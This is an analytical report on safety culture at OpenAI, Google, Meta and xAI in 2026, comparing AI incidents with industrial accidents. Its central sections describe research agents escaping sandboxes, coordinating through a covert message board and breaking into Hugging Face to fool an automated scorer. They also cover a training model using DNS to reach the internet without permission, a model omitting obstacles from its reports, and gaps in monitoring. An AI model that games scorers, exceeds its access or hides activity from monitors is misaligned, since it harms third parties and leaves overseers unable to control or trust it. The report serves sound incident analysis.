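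It is unclear whether the launch date moved to make up for this. Newsbricks' *GPT-6 Astra Delayed as Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has arrived* claims that the events of July delayed the launch by several weeks, but the article is a weak source for this.

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, four to eight weeks after its predecessor. GPT-4 reportedly had six months of testing, which for an October release would have had to start in the spring. An update may need less testing than a new model because testers can reuse their methods and compare results. But tests are becoming harder to design. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Testers then have to build more realistic situations, which takes time.

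### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI handled launches. In three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, an average of at least one every three and a half months.

He explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" with less care than he thinks necessary (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). He criticized iterative deployment, the company's term for releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. He thought this approach had served OpenAI well but had become too dangerous as its models grew more capable. He wrote that the company now needed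 "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

Robinson called his colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). Vaughan viewed NASA's engineers similarly. People Matters quotes Robinson's proposal that frontier laboratories should work the way nuclear plants and major airports do, with several backups for every safeguard and slow, thorough planning, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. He wanted AI companies to learn from people who already work this way. He also said he should have stayed and fought for this change, but that the pace inside OpenAI made doing so nearly impossible (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*).

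A spokesperson answered that OpenAI was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

Robinson's account is strong evidence about the pace of work, since he was responsible for a document that had to be ready at every launch, but weaker evidence that OpenAI shortened particular tests. The examples that press reports take from his essay are agents that escaped control during research and a "kill switch" that failed. None is a launch in which testers ran out of time. OpenAI's reply does not really contradict him, because a company can stop for serious dangers and still be careless at other times.

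### The pauses and the shelved release

The spokesperson's claim about pausing is still true, and it is evidence against any simple account in which OpenAI's safety work weakened until it could no longer delay a product.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also stopped its research systems from running frontier models on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored these tasks one at a time after checking them. Expanded monitoring increased the compute needed for the monitored activity by an estimated 20 percent.

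The September pause began after a model in training tried to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It exploited weak filtering in DNS, the internet's address system, to query an outside chatbot without permission. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and staff were confused when it did not.

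OpenAI had announced a rule for this in August. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary was false. The rule covered training with tools for models at least as capable as a model called Sol, so it probably applied to this run. If it did, staff missed the limit by a wide margin within weeks of OpenAI announcing it.

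OpenAI made good use of the 11-day pause by setting teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems, giving them code and hints. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configurations, which let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. The company fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI itself judged that the repairs were sufficient.

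During this pause, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where it would have liked to show a new model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said OpenAI had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

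OpenAI gave up less by holding back GPT-6.1 than it would have by holding back GPT-6, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. The week before, the company had also released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, apparently while training of its most capable models was stopped. It could do so because a training pause does not delay models that are already finished.

### Standing rules or reactions to incidents

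A company that stops only after something has gone wrong is relying on a lagging indicator. Stopping because a rule written in advance requires it is better evidence that the company's safeguards work under pressure.

| Stop in 2026 | What prompted it | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks with code or internet tools, summer | The Hugging Face incident | None reported |
| Two-week training pause and hold on the largest run, August | The incident, and early signs that Astra might be "Critical" | Preparedness Framework, in part |
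| Astra workloads on less secure systems, August | Astra's possible "Critical" level | New security requirements |
| 11-day pause, September | A model's unauthorized internet access | None reported |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Failed tests before launch | Testing before release |

The framework and the July attack both contributed to the August stops. The framework already required safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model, and OpenAI acted when it knew only that Astra might be one. Unlike the managers of *Columbia*'s last flight, it treated missing evidence as a reason for caution. But the attack had also shown that OpenAI's existing sandboxes did not meet the requirement. Without it, OpenAI might well have considered them good enough.

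The September training pause was a reaction to an incident, but OpenAI shelved the planned release because of a problem it found in its own tests, before any customer had used the model. At the GPT-6 launch, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had said the company must be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when it was not confident enough in safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI shelved the release for a similar reason less than four weeks later. The decision came after a summer of incidents, while regulators and the press were watching closely, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have made it a year earlier.

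It is also unclear which rule GPT-6.1 broke. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Honesty is not one of them, so Jain's "extremely high bar" seems to be a separate standard. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, although it had found that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This may have been a much milder fault than GPT-6.1's, and OpenAI disclosed it. But the company does not seem to have published the results a model must achieve, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that stopped GPT-6.1 or OpenAI had relaxed it.

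## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which can execute programs and work for long periods without a person directing each step. OpenAI meant to keep each agent in its own sandbox, with no access to the internet or other agents. Some agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service they needed for their work, and used the service to contact one another and reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

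OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their results.

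OpenAI employees had noticed parts of the problem over six weeks before the attack. For a comparison with industrial accidents, this matters more than the agents' behaviour, which attracted most of the attention.

### Who noticed what

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some unauthorized internet access | No known report to the leaders of incident response |
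| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning, which responders traced to a cyber evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found an administrator-level break-in at the internal service | They rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
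| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network | OpenAI traced it to its agents and on 20 July linked them to Hugging Face |

Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. OpenAI has not named the team that knew or said whom that team told. According to the company, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board on 5 and 6 July. WIRED reported that OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in August that "we weren’t aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

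The alert of 27 June makes this harder to explain. Incident responders had connected it to the message board more than a week before the July repairs, but their leaders still did not have this information. When WIRED asked why employees had not passed it on, a spokesperson repeated that, with the benefit of hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

OpenAI offers a partial explanation in its finding that misbehaving agents did not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A researcher may have seen an agent leaving notes for other agents as another oddity of training, since models often cheat, and a security responder may have thought suspicious scanning from a hacking test meant the test was working as intended. This is a guess about how people reasoned, but if it is right, each decision was sensible on its own, like those of the managers responsible for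 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

After its repairs in early July, OpenAI resumed the activity before anyone understood what had caused the damage, as NASA had done after the foam strike on *Atlantis* in October 2002. OpenAI did more than NASA, because it took the damaged service offline and closed the holes it knew about. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board as a side effect. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the board and the internet access existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. By 8 July the agents had built a new board.

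OpenAI seems to have missed other signs completely. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before* describes evidence found by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher. From 13 May, agents had used two hijacked Hugging Face accounts to send unusual files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for weaknesses. There was no evidence that they got in. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had described. Two people familiar with a separate case, involving the software repository RubyGems, said OpenAI's employees learned that its agents were responsible only after an outside group had found out.

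OpenAI has become more direct about its mistakes over time. In early August, two of its staff described the agents' activity at a security conference, and Eastland reported in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that the message boards had gone undetected. Three weeks later, the company disclosed what the internal team had seen in May. Both accounts can be accurate if nobody noticed the first messages. The technical report states that early signals "could" have led to an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, OpenAI writes that they "should" have, and accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings contributed to the incident.

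### Monitoring in products and in research

OpenAI's products have several protections that the evaluation lacked. Filters block dangerous cyber requests, and the model has standing instructions to stay within its task. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters, because an evaluation cannot measure how well a model attacks software if the model refuses to do it.

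That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which need not interfere with a test. OpenAI already had software that looked for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. It covered many of the company's main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. WIRED noted that OpenAI had not clearly explained the gap. Perhaps the company expected serious harm to come from released products and trusted the sandboxes to contain everything else. As a result, a highly capable research model had less supervision during a hacking test than a released model doing a customer's programming. Similarly, BP ran hazardous startups at its Texas City refinery with the control-room staffing of an ordinary day.

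OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already improved the monitoring using what it knew about this incident, so catching the same incident is weaker evidence that the monitoring works. Staff also might not have acted on the alert. They received one on 27 June and let the evaluation continue, and in September a flagged training run went on for hours.

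In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The model's tendency to attack systems outside its task fell by a factor of more than 100. If further experiments confirm this result, protections that are fairly easy to add could make such tests much safer, though they might also change the behaviour that the testers want to measure.

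### What the new plan suggests about the old one

OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the attack. It is now adding rules about which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI describes this as centralizing its incident response.

The new rules suggest that responsibility was unclear. They do not prove that nobody could have stopped the evaluation in June, because they may only have clarified a power that someone already had. Several specialist teams could each have recognized part of the problem, but no one seems to have had the job of putting the parts together. The first two steps of the British procedure for reorganizations are to list every safety task and write a name beside it. Those steps would probably have exposed this gap if someone had thought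 to list dealing with misbehaving agents as a task.

The shutdown in July points to a more practical weakness, which is that nobody at OpenAI seems to have had a complete list of where the research models involved were running. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and by 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of models. On 29 July the company found another version still in use and shut that down too. Staff were also rebuilding compromised systems that week, which explains some of the delay. Responders presumably also had no tool that could stop all evaluations of a given type across the company, since OpenAI is still building one.

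The plan centralizes incident response but leaves the safety teams inside the research organization. A responder may therefore gain the authority to stop a run while the people best able to interpret the agents' behaviour still report to the executive whose research would be interrupted. Clear decision rights would reduce this problem if the responder can use them without that executive's agreement.

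### Faults, latent conditions and unknowns

| Finding | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Previously unknown flaws in the internal service and in Hugging Face's systems | Technical fault | OpenAI's account |
| Tasks that agents could not solve as intended | Technical fault | OpenAI's account |
| Training that sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings | Technical fault that lay dormant | OpenAI's account |
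| No monitoring of the agents' reasoning during these evaluations | Latent condition | OpenAI's account |
| Unclear responsibility for misbehaving agents | Latent condition | Inference from the missed warnings and the new plan |
| No quick way to stop every affected run | Latent condition | Inference from the new tool and the slow shutdown |
| Why the May observation did not reach security leaders | Unknown | – |
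| Why on-call staff let the June evaluation continue | Unknown | – |
| Whether deadlines, workload or staffing influenced either decision | Unknown | – |

The on-call advice of 27 June resembles what Reason calls an active failure, since the staff who gave it were working directly with the system. It is unclear whether it was also a case of normalization of deviance. OpenAI's staff were used to models that cheat, but Vaughan's term describes a repeated process, and the public record contains only one decision to let an evaluation continue after an alert, with no account of the reasoning behind it.

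The remaining unknowns mostly concern people, because no independent investigator has published an inquiry into their part in the incident. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said it noted any removals important to its conclusions. The assignment excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it had not wanted to discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some of its judgments in drafting the report. Its findings provide strong evidence about the agents but almost no evidence about why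 staff acted as they did.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw OpenAI's review, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the findings (OpenAI, 2026). The resulting document is a detailed chronology of what the agents did. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, faults it for including none of the employees' reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. The Columbia investigators, by contrast, could quote Rodney Rocha's request for photographs and trace what each manager did with it.

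A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after a plane crash. METR itself has called for independent root cause investigations, which it expects could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Existing law may not produce such an investigation. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European Union requires developers to report serious incidents involving their most capable models only once a model is on the market, and the research model was never on the market. In the United States, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its evidence, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. OpenAI is also continuing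 a separate review of how it responds when models misbehave in training and evaluation, and may publish its own findings.

### The merger and the order of events

The press reported on 10 July that OpenAI was merging its safety teams into research, and the attack on Hugging Face began the next day. The order of events mostly rules out a connection between the two.

The agents started using the message board on 12 May. The internal team saw some of the activity about two weeks later, and on-call staff gave their advice on 27 June. The agents regained internet access on 8 July. New reporting lines were announced around 10 July, too late to explain any of these events unless staff had already been working under them for weeks.

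Preparations for the merger could still have distracted people. At about the time responders were repairing the damaged service, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. A confusing warning is harder to follow up when a leader is departing and a reorganization is unfinished. However, no published account links the departure or the reorganization to a particular decision, and both came too late to affect the team that noticed something in May.

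The merger probably did little to delay OpenAI's discovery of the attack, though the dates alone don't rule out a delay. OpenAI did not realize what its agents had done until 20 July. The software that might have caught them sooner was not running on the evaluation, and this was already the case before the merger. The alert that finally led OpenAI to the agents came from a security tool, after they had begun attacking the company's own network.

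The reported end of the Preparedness team came even later, at the end of July, so it does not explain the attack or the delay in discovering it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. WIRED adds the Chinese developer Moonshot to the list, which did not include Google. None of these companies went through OpenAI's merger, so this kind of incident can happen without it. Capable agents, imperfect sandboxes and tests that reward agents for hacking may be enough to cause one.

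The comparison does not rule out organizational causes. OpenAI's structure may have made its incident larger or harder to notice than the others, but too little is public about the cases at Meta and Moonshot to check. The companies also compete, so they could share an organizational cause such as production pressure. Meta has also reorganized its AI research, which makes it a poor example of a stable company.

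OpenAI's earlier reorganizations are harder to rule out as a factor, because latent conditions can develop over years. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into security and monitoring, and weaknesses in both areas contributed to the attack two years later. This is the best argument for a longer-term connection. However, OpenAI had since built monitoring that worked well enough to use on many training runs, but did not use it here, and none of the teams it closed is known to have been responsible for applying it. The case for a connection would be stronger with evidence that someone who used to watch such evaluations lost that job in a reorganization.

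The missed warnings could support Mark Chen's argument for the merger, that safety work had become too hard to coordinate. If the team that noticed the agents in May worked in research, closer contact with safety staff might have helped it recognize the danger. But the leaders who did not receive the warnings were responsible for incident response, and joining safety to research does not by itself connect them better to either group.

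### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. At least two of them had helped investigate the attack, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) describes all three as instrumental in the investigation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

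In their open letter, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a report in The Information about new OpenAI models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive about it.

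OpenAI answered on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Financial Express reports that the company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising such concerns. OpenAI gave no more specific reasons, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

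The two sides agree that OpenAI objected to how the researchers handled information, but disagree about whether this was the real reason for the dismissals and whether the researchers broke any rule. OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved or what the additional breach was. It is also unverified whether the executives and board members the researchers mention had approved the conversations at issue. A company can have good reasons to keep such details private, and dismissed employees have an interest in presenting themselves well, so the public evidence does not settle who is right.

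Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from its work with METR. OpenAI instead agreed in November to let METR and three other organizations examine its safety work. The researchers also worried that former colleagues would now be afraid to speak, which is harder to check. Such fear would matter because OpenAI's new escalation rules depend partly on employees reporting strange behaviour before they know whether it is serious, and outside investigators need employees who will explain what they saw. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who do not know what the three did wrong may find it safer to say less.

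## Merged and reorganized research divisions at Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI mostly moved its safety staff between teams. Google, Meta and xAI merged or rebuilt whole research divisions, so the people who made the models also got new managers, new colleagues and sometimes a new employer.

A merger can weaken safety work even if nobody intends to cut it. Each organization brings its own rules for testing and approval, and until managers choose between them, staff may follow whichever they know best or whichever are quicker. Responsibility becomes unclear when two people used to approve the same kind of decision and each now assumes that the other does it. When people move, staff also lose informal contacts that no organization chart shows, such as the engineer a content moderator knew to call about a strange result. Managers spend months on budgets, job titles and reporting lines, which leaves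 them less time to look into odd test results.

Human Factors 101's *Organisational change* uses Reason's model to explain how a badly managed reorganization makes holes in the layers of defence. It can make an accident more likely and leave people less able to deal with one. At the nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, a restructuring drastically increased workloads about a year before an uncontrolled nuclear reaction killed two workers in 1999. BP's merger with Amoco had several of these effects at once, and BP did not formally assess them.

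The relevant questions for each AI developer are whether the company published an assessment of the restructuring, who approved releases before and after it, and whether it caused a later failure. The restructuring can be considered a cause only if it weakened a safeguard that could have prevented the failure.

### Google

Until April 2023, Google had two main AI research groups: Google Brain, which began inside the company, and DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the 20 April merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. The new unit, Google DeepMind (2023), wrote that the changes would speed up its progress and help it develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly". It does not appear to have published an assessment of how the merger would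 affect particular safety tasks.

Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind, became the unit's chief executive. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, became its chief scientist but reported directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The Next Web. If Hassabis and Dean had disagreed about whether a model was ready, Pichai might have had to decide. SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023) mentions a new scientific board to oversee the unit's research, though that role would not necessarily include approving releases.

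The two groups also reviewed risky work differently. DeepMind used an internal committee of senior staff. Google had a central Responsible Innovation team that checked projects against the company's published AI Principles. WIRED reported in January 2024 that the team's founder had left and that Google was moving the team into its trust and safety division.

In April 2024 Pichai transferred the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. In October he also moved the Gemini chatbot team there, partly to get new models into the chatbot faster. By the end of the year, Hassabis therefore oversaw the development of Google's main models, much of the research on their safety, and the chatbot many people used to access them.

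Google also kept existing safety bodies and added new ones during these years. DeepMind's review committee continued as the Responsibility and Safety Council, led by two senior executives. A second council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, focused on extreme risks from very capable systems. In early 2024 the company created an organization for AI safety and alignment, and that May it published its first safety framework. BP, by contrast, dismantled Amoco's process safety group after the two companies merged.

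The best-known complaint about Google's safety work since then is that it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a model card, Google's name for a system card, at the same time. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" version, and within days anyone could use it in the free chatbot. Google had promised the White House in 2023 and an international summit in Seoul in 2024 that it would report publicly on the safety of important new models.

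Google answered that it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. The six-page card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the documentation meagre and saw it as part of a race to the bottom. Other experts noted that it left out Google's safety framework. Google added more detail later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside organizations, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had tested the model.

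If Google had finished its tests by 25 March, as it said, the card's late publication did not directly make users less safe. It did prevent outsiders from checking the tests during the first three weeks of public use. The "experimental" label is more worrying, because a developer that can postpone its safety report by choosing a label can easily release a model before the report is ready. Other companies had similar problems, and Dataconomy mentions criticism of both Google and OpenAI for rushing safety tests and reporting on them slowly.

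The merger of Brain and DeepMind probably did not cause the delay. Google DeepMind published a technical report on the first Gemini model on its launch day in December 2023, eight months after the merger, so the new unit could produce such reports on time. The chatbot team's move in October 2024 is a more plausible cause, because it was meant to speed up deployment and came only five months before the late card. But Google attributed the delay to a policy for experimental models, and nobody has reported confusion between the two teams over who should write the card. Production pressure seems a likelier explanation than unclear ownership, though this too is an inference.

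### Meta

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The team had looked for problems in how the company trained its AI systems, such as data that left out some groups of people. Most of its members joined the group developing generative AI products, and others went to work on AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the team's former members would still support this work across the company.

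As in the earlier hypothetical about splitting a testing team, people kept their jobs, but Meta no longer had one group that could see all the work. Meta does not appear to have published a list of the team's tasks or said who took them over.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal Meta guidelines allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. Reuters also reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the guidelines. These reviewers made a bad decision, and it is not clear that dispersing the Responsible AI team contributed to it. The team might have objected, but there is no evidence that Meta would have consulted it.

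In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, a data company. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Fortune (2026), staff felt "whiplashed" as he and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rebuilt the AI team from the ground up.

| Date | Change at Meta |
|---|---|
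| June 2025 | Creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| August 2025 | Division of the Labs into four teams and a pause in most hiring |
| October 2025 | About 600 job cuts in the Labs |
| March 2026 | A separate unit for applied AI engineering |
| By June 2026 | 8,000 job cuts across Meta, and 7,000 employees reassigned to AI teams |

A Verge article copied by techyes describes the memo behind the August change. One of the four teams, TBD Lab, would train Meta's most important models, and the others would cover research, products and infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that Maher Saba, who led the new unit in March, answered to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, while building a "data engine" to improve the models of Wang's division. The June figures come from *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (Chandler, 2026), an article in a minor outlet.

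Meta made each of these changes less than six months after the previous one. It therefore could not have followed the British advice to review a reorganization after six months to a year, because the structure would already have changed again. Even Meta's own managers would have found it hard to attribute a decline in safety work to any one of the changes.

Wang explained the October cuts in a memo to staff, writing that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and each person would be more "load-bearing". Slow decision-making is a reasonable complaint, but some of those conversations may be the informal contacts through which people hear about problems. A single resignation also leaves a bigger gap when each person is responsible for more, as NASA found when it had only one person left in important technical areas. TBD Lab lost nobody in these cuts.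 In the same week, Meta also cut jobs among the employees who reviewed its products for privacy and other risks, because it had automated much of their work.

Zuckerberg's description of Meta's core superintelligence team is evidence against strong production pressure, at least in research. He said the team had a flat structure and no top-down deadlines, and compared it to "a group science project" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*). Researchers without a deadline have less reason to rush a test. However, a flat structure makes it less clear who can refuse a release. His description also covered only the core team, and other parts of Meta turn that team's models into products.

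Meta has delayed its Muse models several times, mostly for reasons other than safety. The Information cites a March 2026 New York Times report that the company had postponed new models because they performed worse than its rivals'. Meta released the first, Muse Spark, in April, but outside developers had to wait for access. The stated causes were bugs and infrastructure, and the Miami Herald notes that neither Meta nor the Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a safety problem.

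In September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. If so, someone at Meta was able to put safety before a launch. The evidence is limited, because he was suggesting at the time that the industry did not need to slow down, and the example helped his case. He also didn't identify anyone on the safety staff who had stopped the release, and a delay he chose himself would not show that they could have forced one.

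Responsibility for safety work at Meta was still changing in the autumn of 2026. In June Meta had hired the three founders and some of the staff of Virtue AI, a company that tests and protects AI systems. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that they would strengthen the security of Meta's AI agents. The founders were used to working together but were to report to two different managers. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, Bo Li and Dawn Song would report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the Labs, and Sanmi Koyejo to the head of Meta's long-standing research lab.

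Four months later Meta let them go. Spokesman Andy Stone attributed this to different working styles, according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026). "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," he said, adding that the Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

The group probably had not become indispensable in four months. But other employees may have handed tasks to it, and Meta has not said whether they took those tasks back. No known failure resulted from the departure. Too little is public about the break-ins by Meta's models during testing to connect them with any of the company's reorganizations.

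### xAI

Elon Musk's xAI merged with his social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, took over both in February 2026. The second merger created a company valued at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In October SpaceX renamed its AI division for the second time since the takeover, to SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026).

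When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that integrating acquired businesses "is inherently complex, costly and time-consuming" and that it was still restructuring, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. This warning was about financial risk, and neither xAI nor SpaceX appears to have published an assessment of which safety tasks the mergers would affect.

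#### Three failures in 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers users in its own app and posts publicly on X. It had three widely reported failures in 2025, all of which xAI attributed to changes in its instructions or software.

| Month in 2025 | What Grok did | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee changed its instructions without asking anyone |
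| May | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone made an unauthorized change to its instructions |
| July | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | A software update made it imitate extreme posts on X for 16 hours |

The February failure came a month before the merger with X, so the merger cannot have caused it. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". That may explain why the employee made the change, but not why one person could change a public chatbot's instructions without approval. xAI removed the instruction after users noticed it. Three months later, somebody again changed Grok's instructions without permission, so the company had apparently not fixed the weakness. It then promised to prevent employees from making such changes without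 review and to monitor Grok around the clock.

The July failure involved X more directly, because Grok's answers reflected views in posts there. But Grok had used posts on X since 2023, well before the companies merged. Nobody has shown that the merger removed a check that would have caught the faulty update.

xAI's safety documents also came late. The company missed its own deadline for a final safety framework, according to Dataconomy, and in July it released Grok 4 without a system card. It said it had tested the model but gave no details, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework, and its first model card came out at about the same time.

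AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes the framework's main rule for risks from a model's own aims. The rule allowed xAI to release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The critique argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. The threshold also seems very generous even as a limit on lying.

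#### The image scandal

The most serious failure began in December 2025, when xAI added Grok's image editor to X. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person, and many asked it to undress women. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Common Sense Media, a child safety organization, tested Grok that month, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's risk "Unacceptable".

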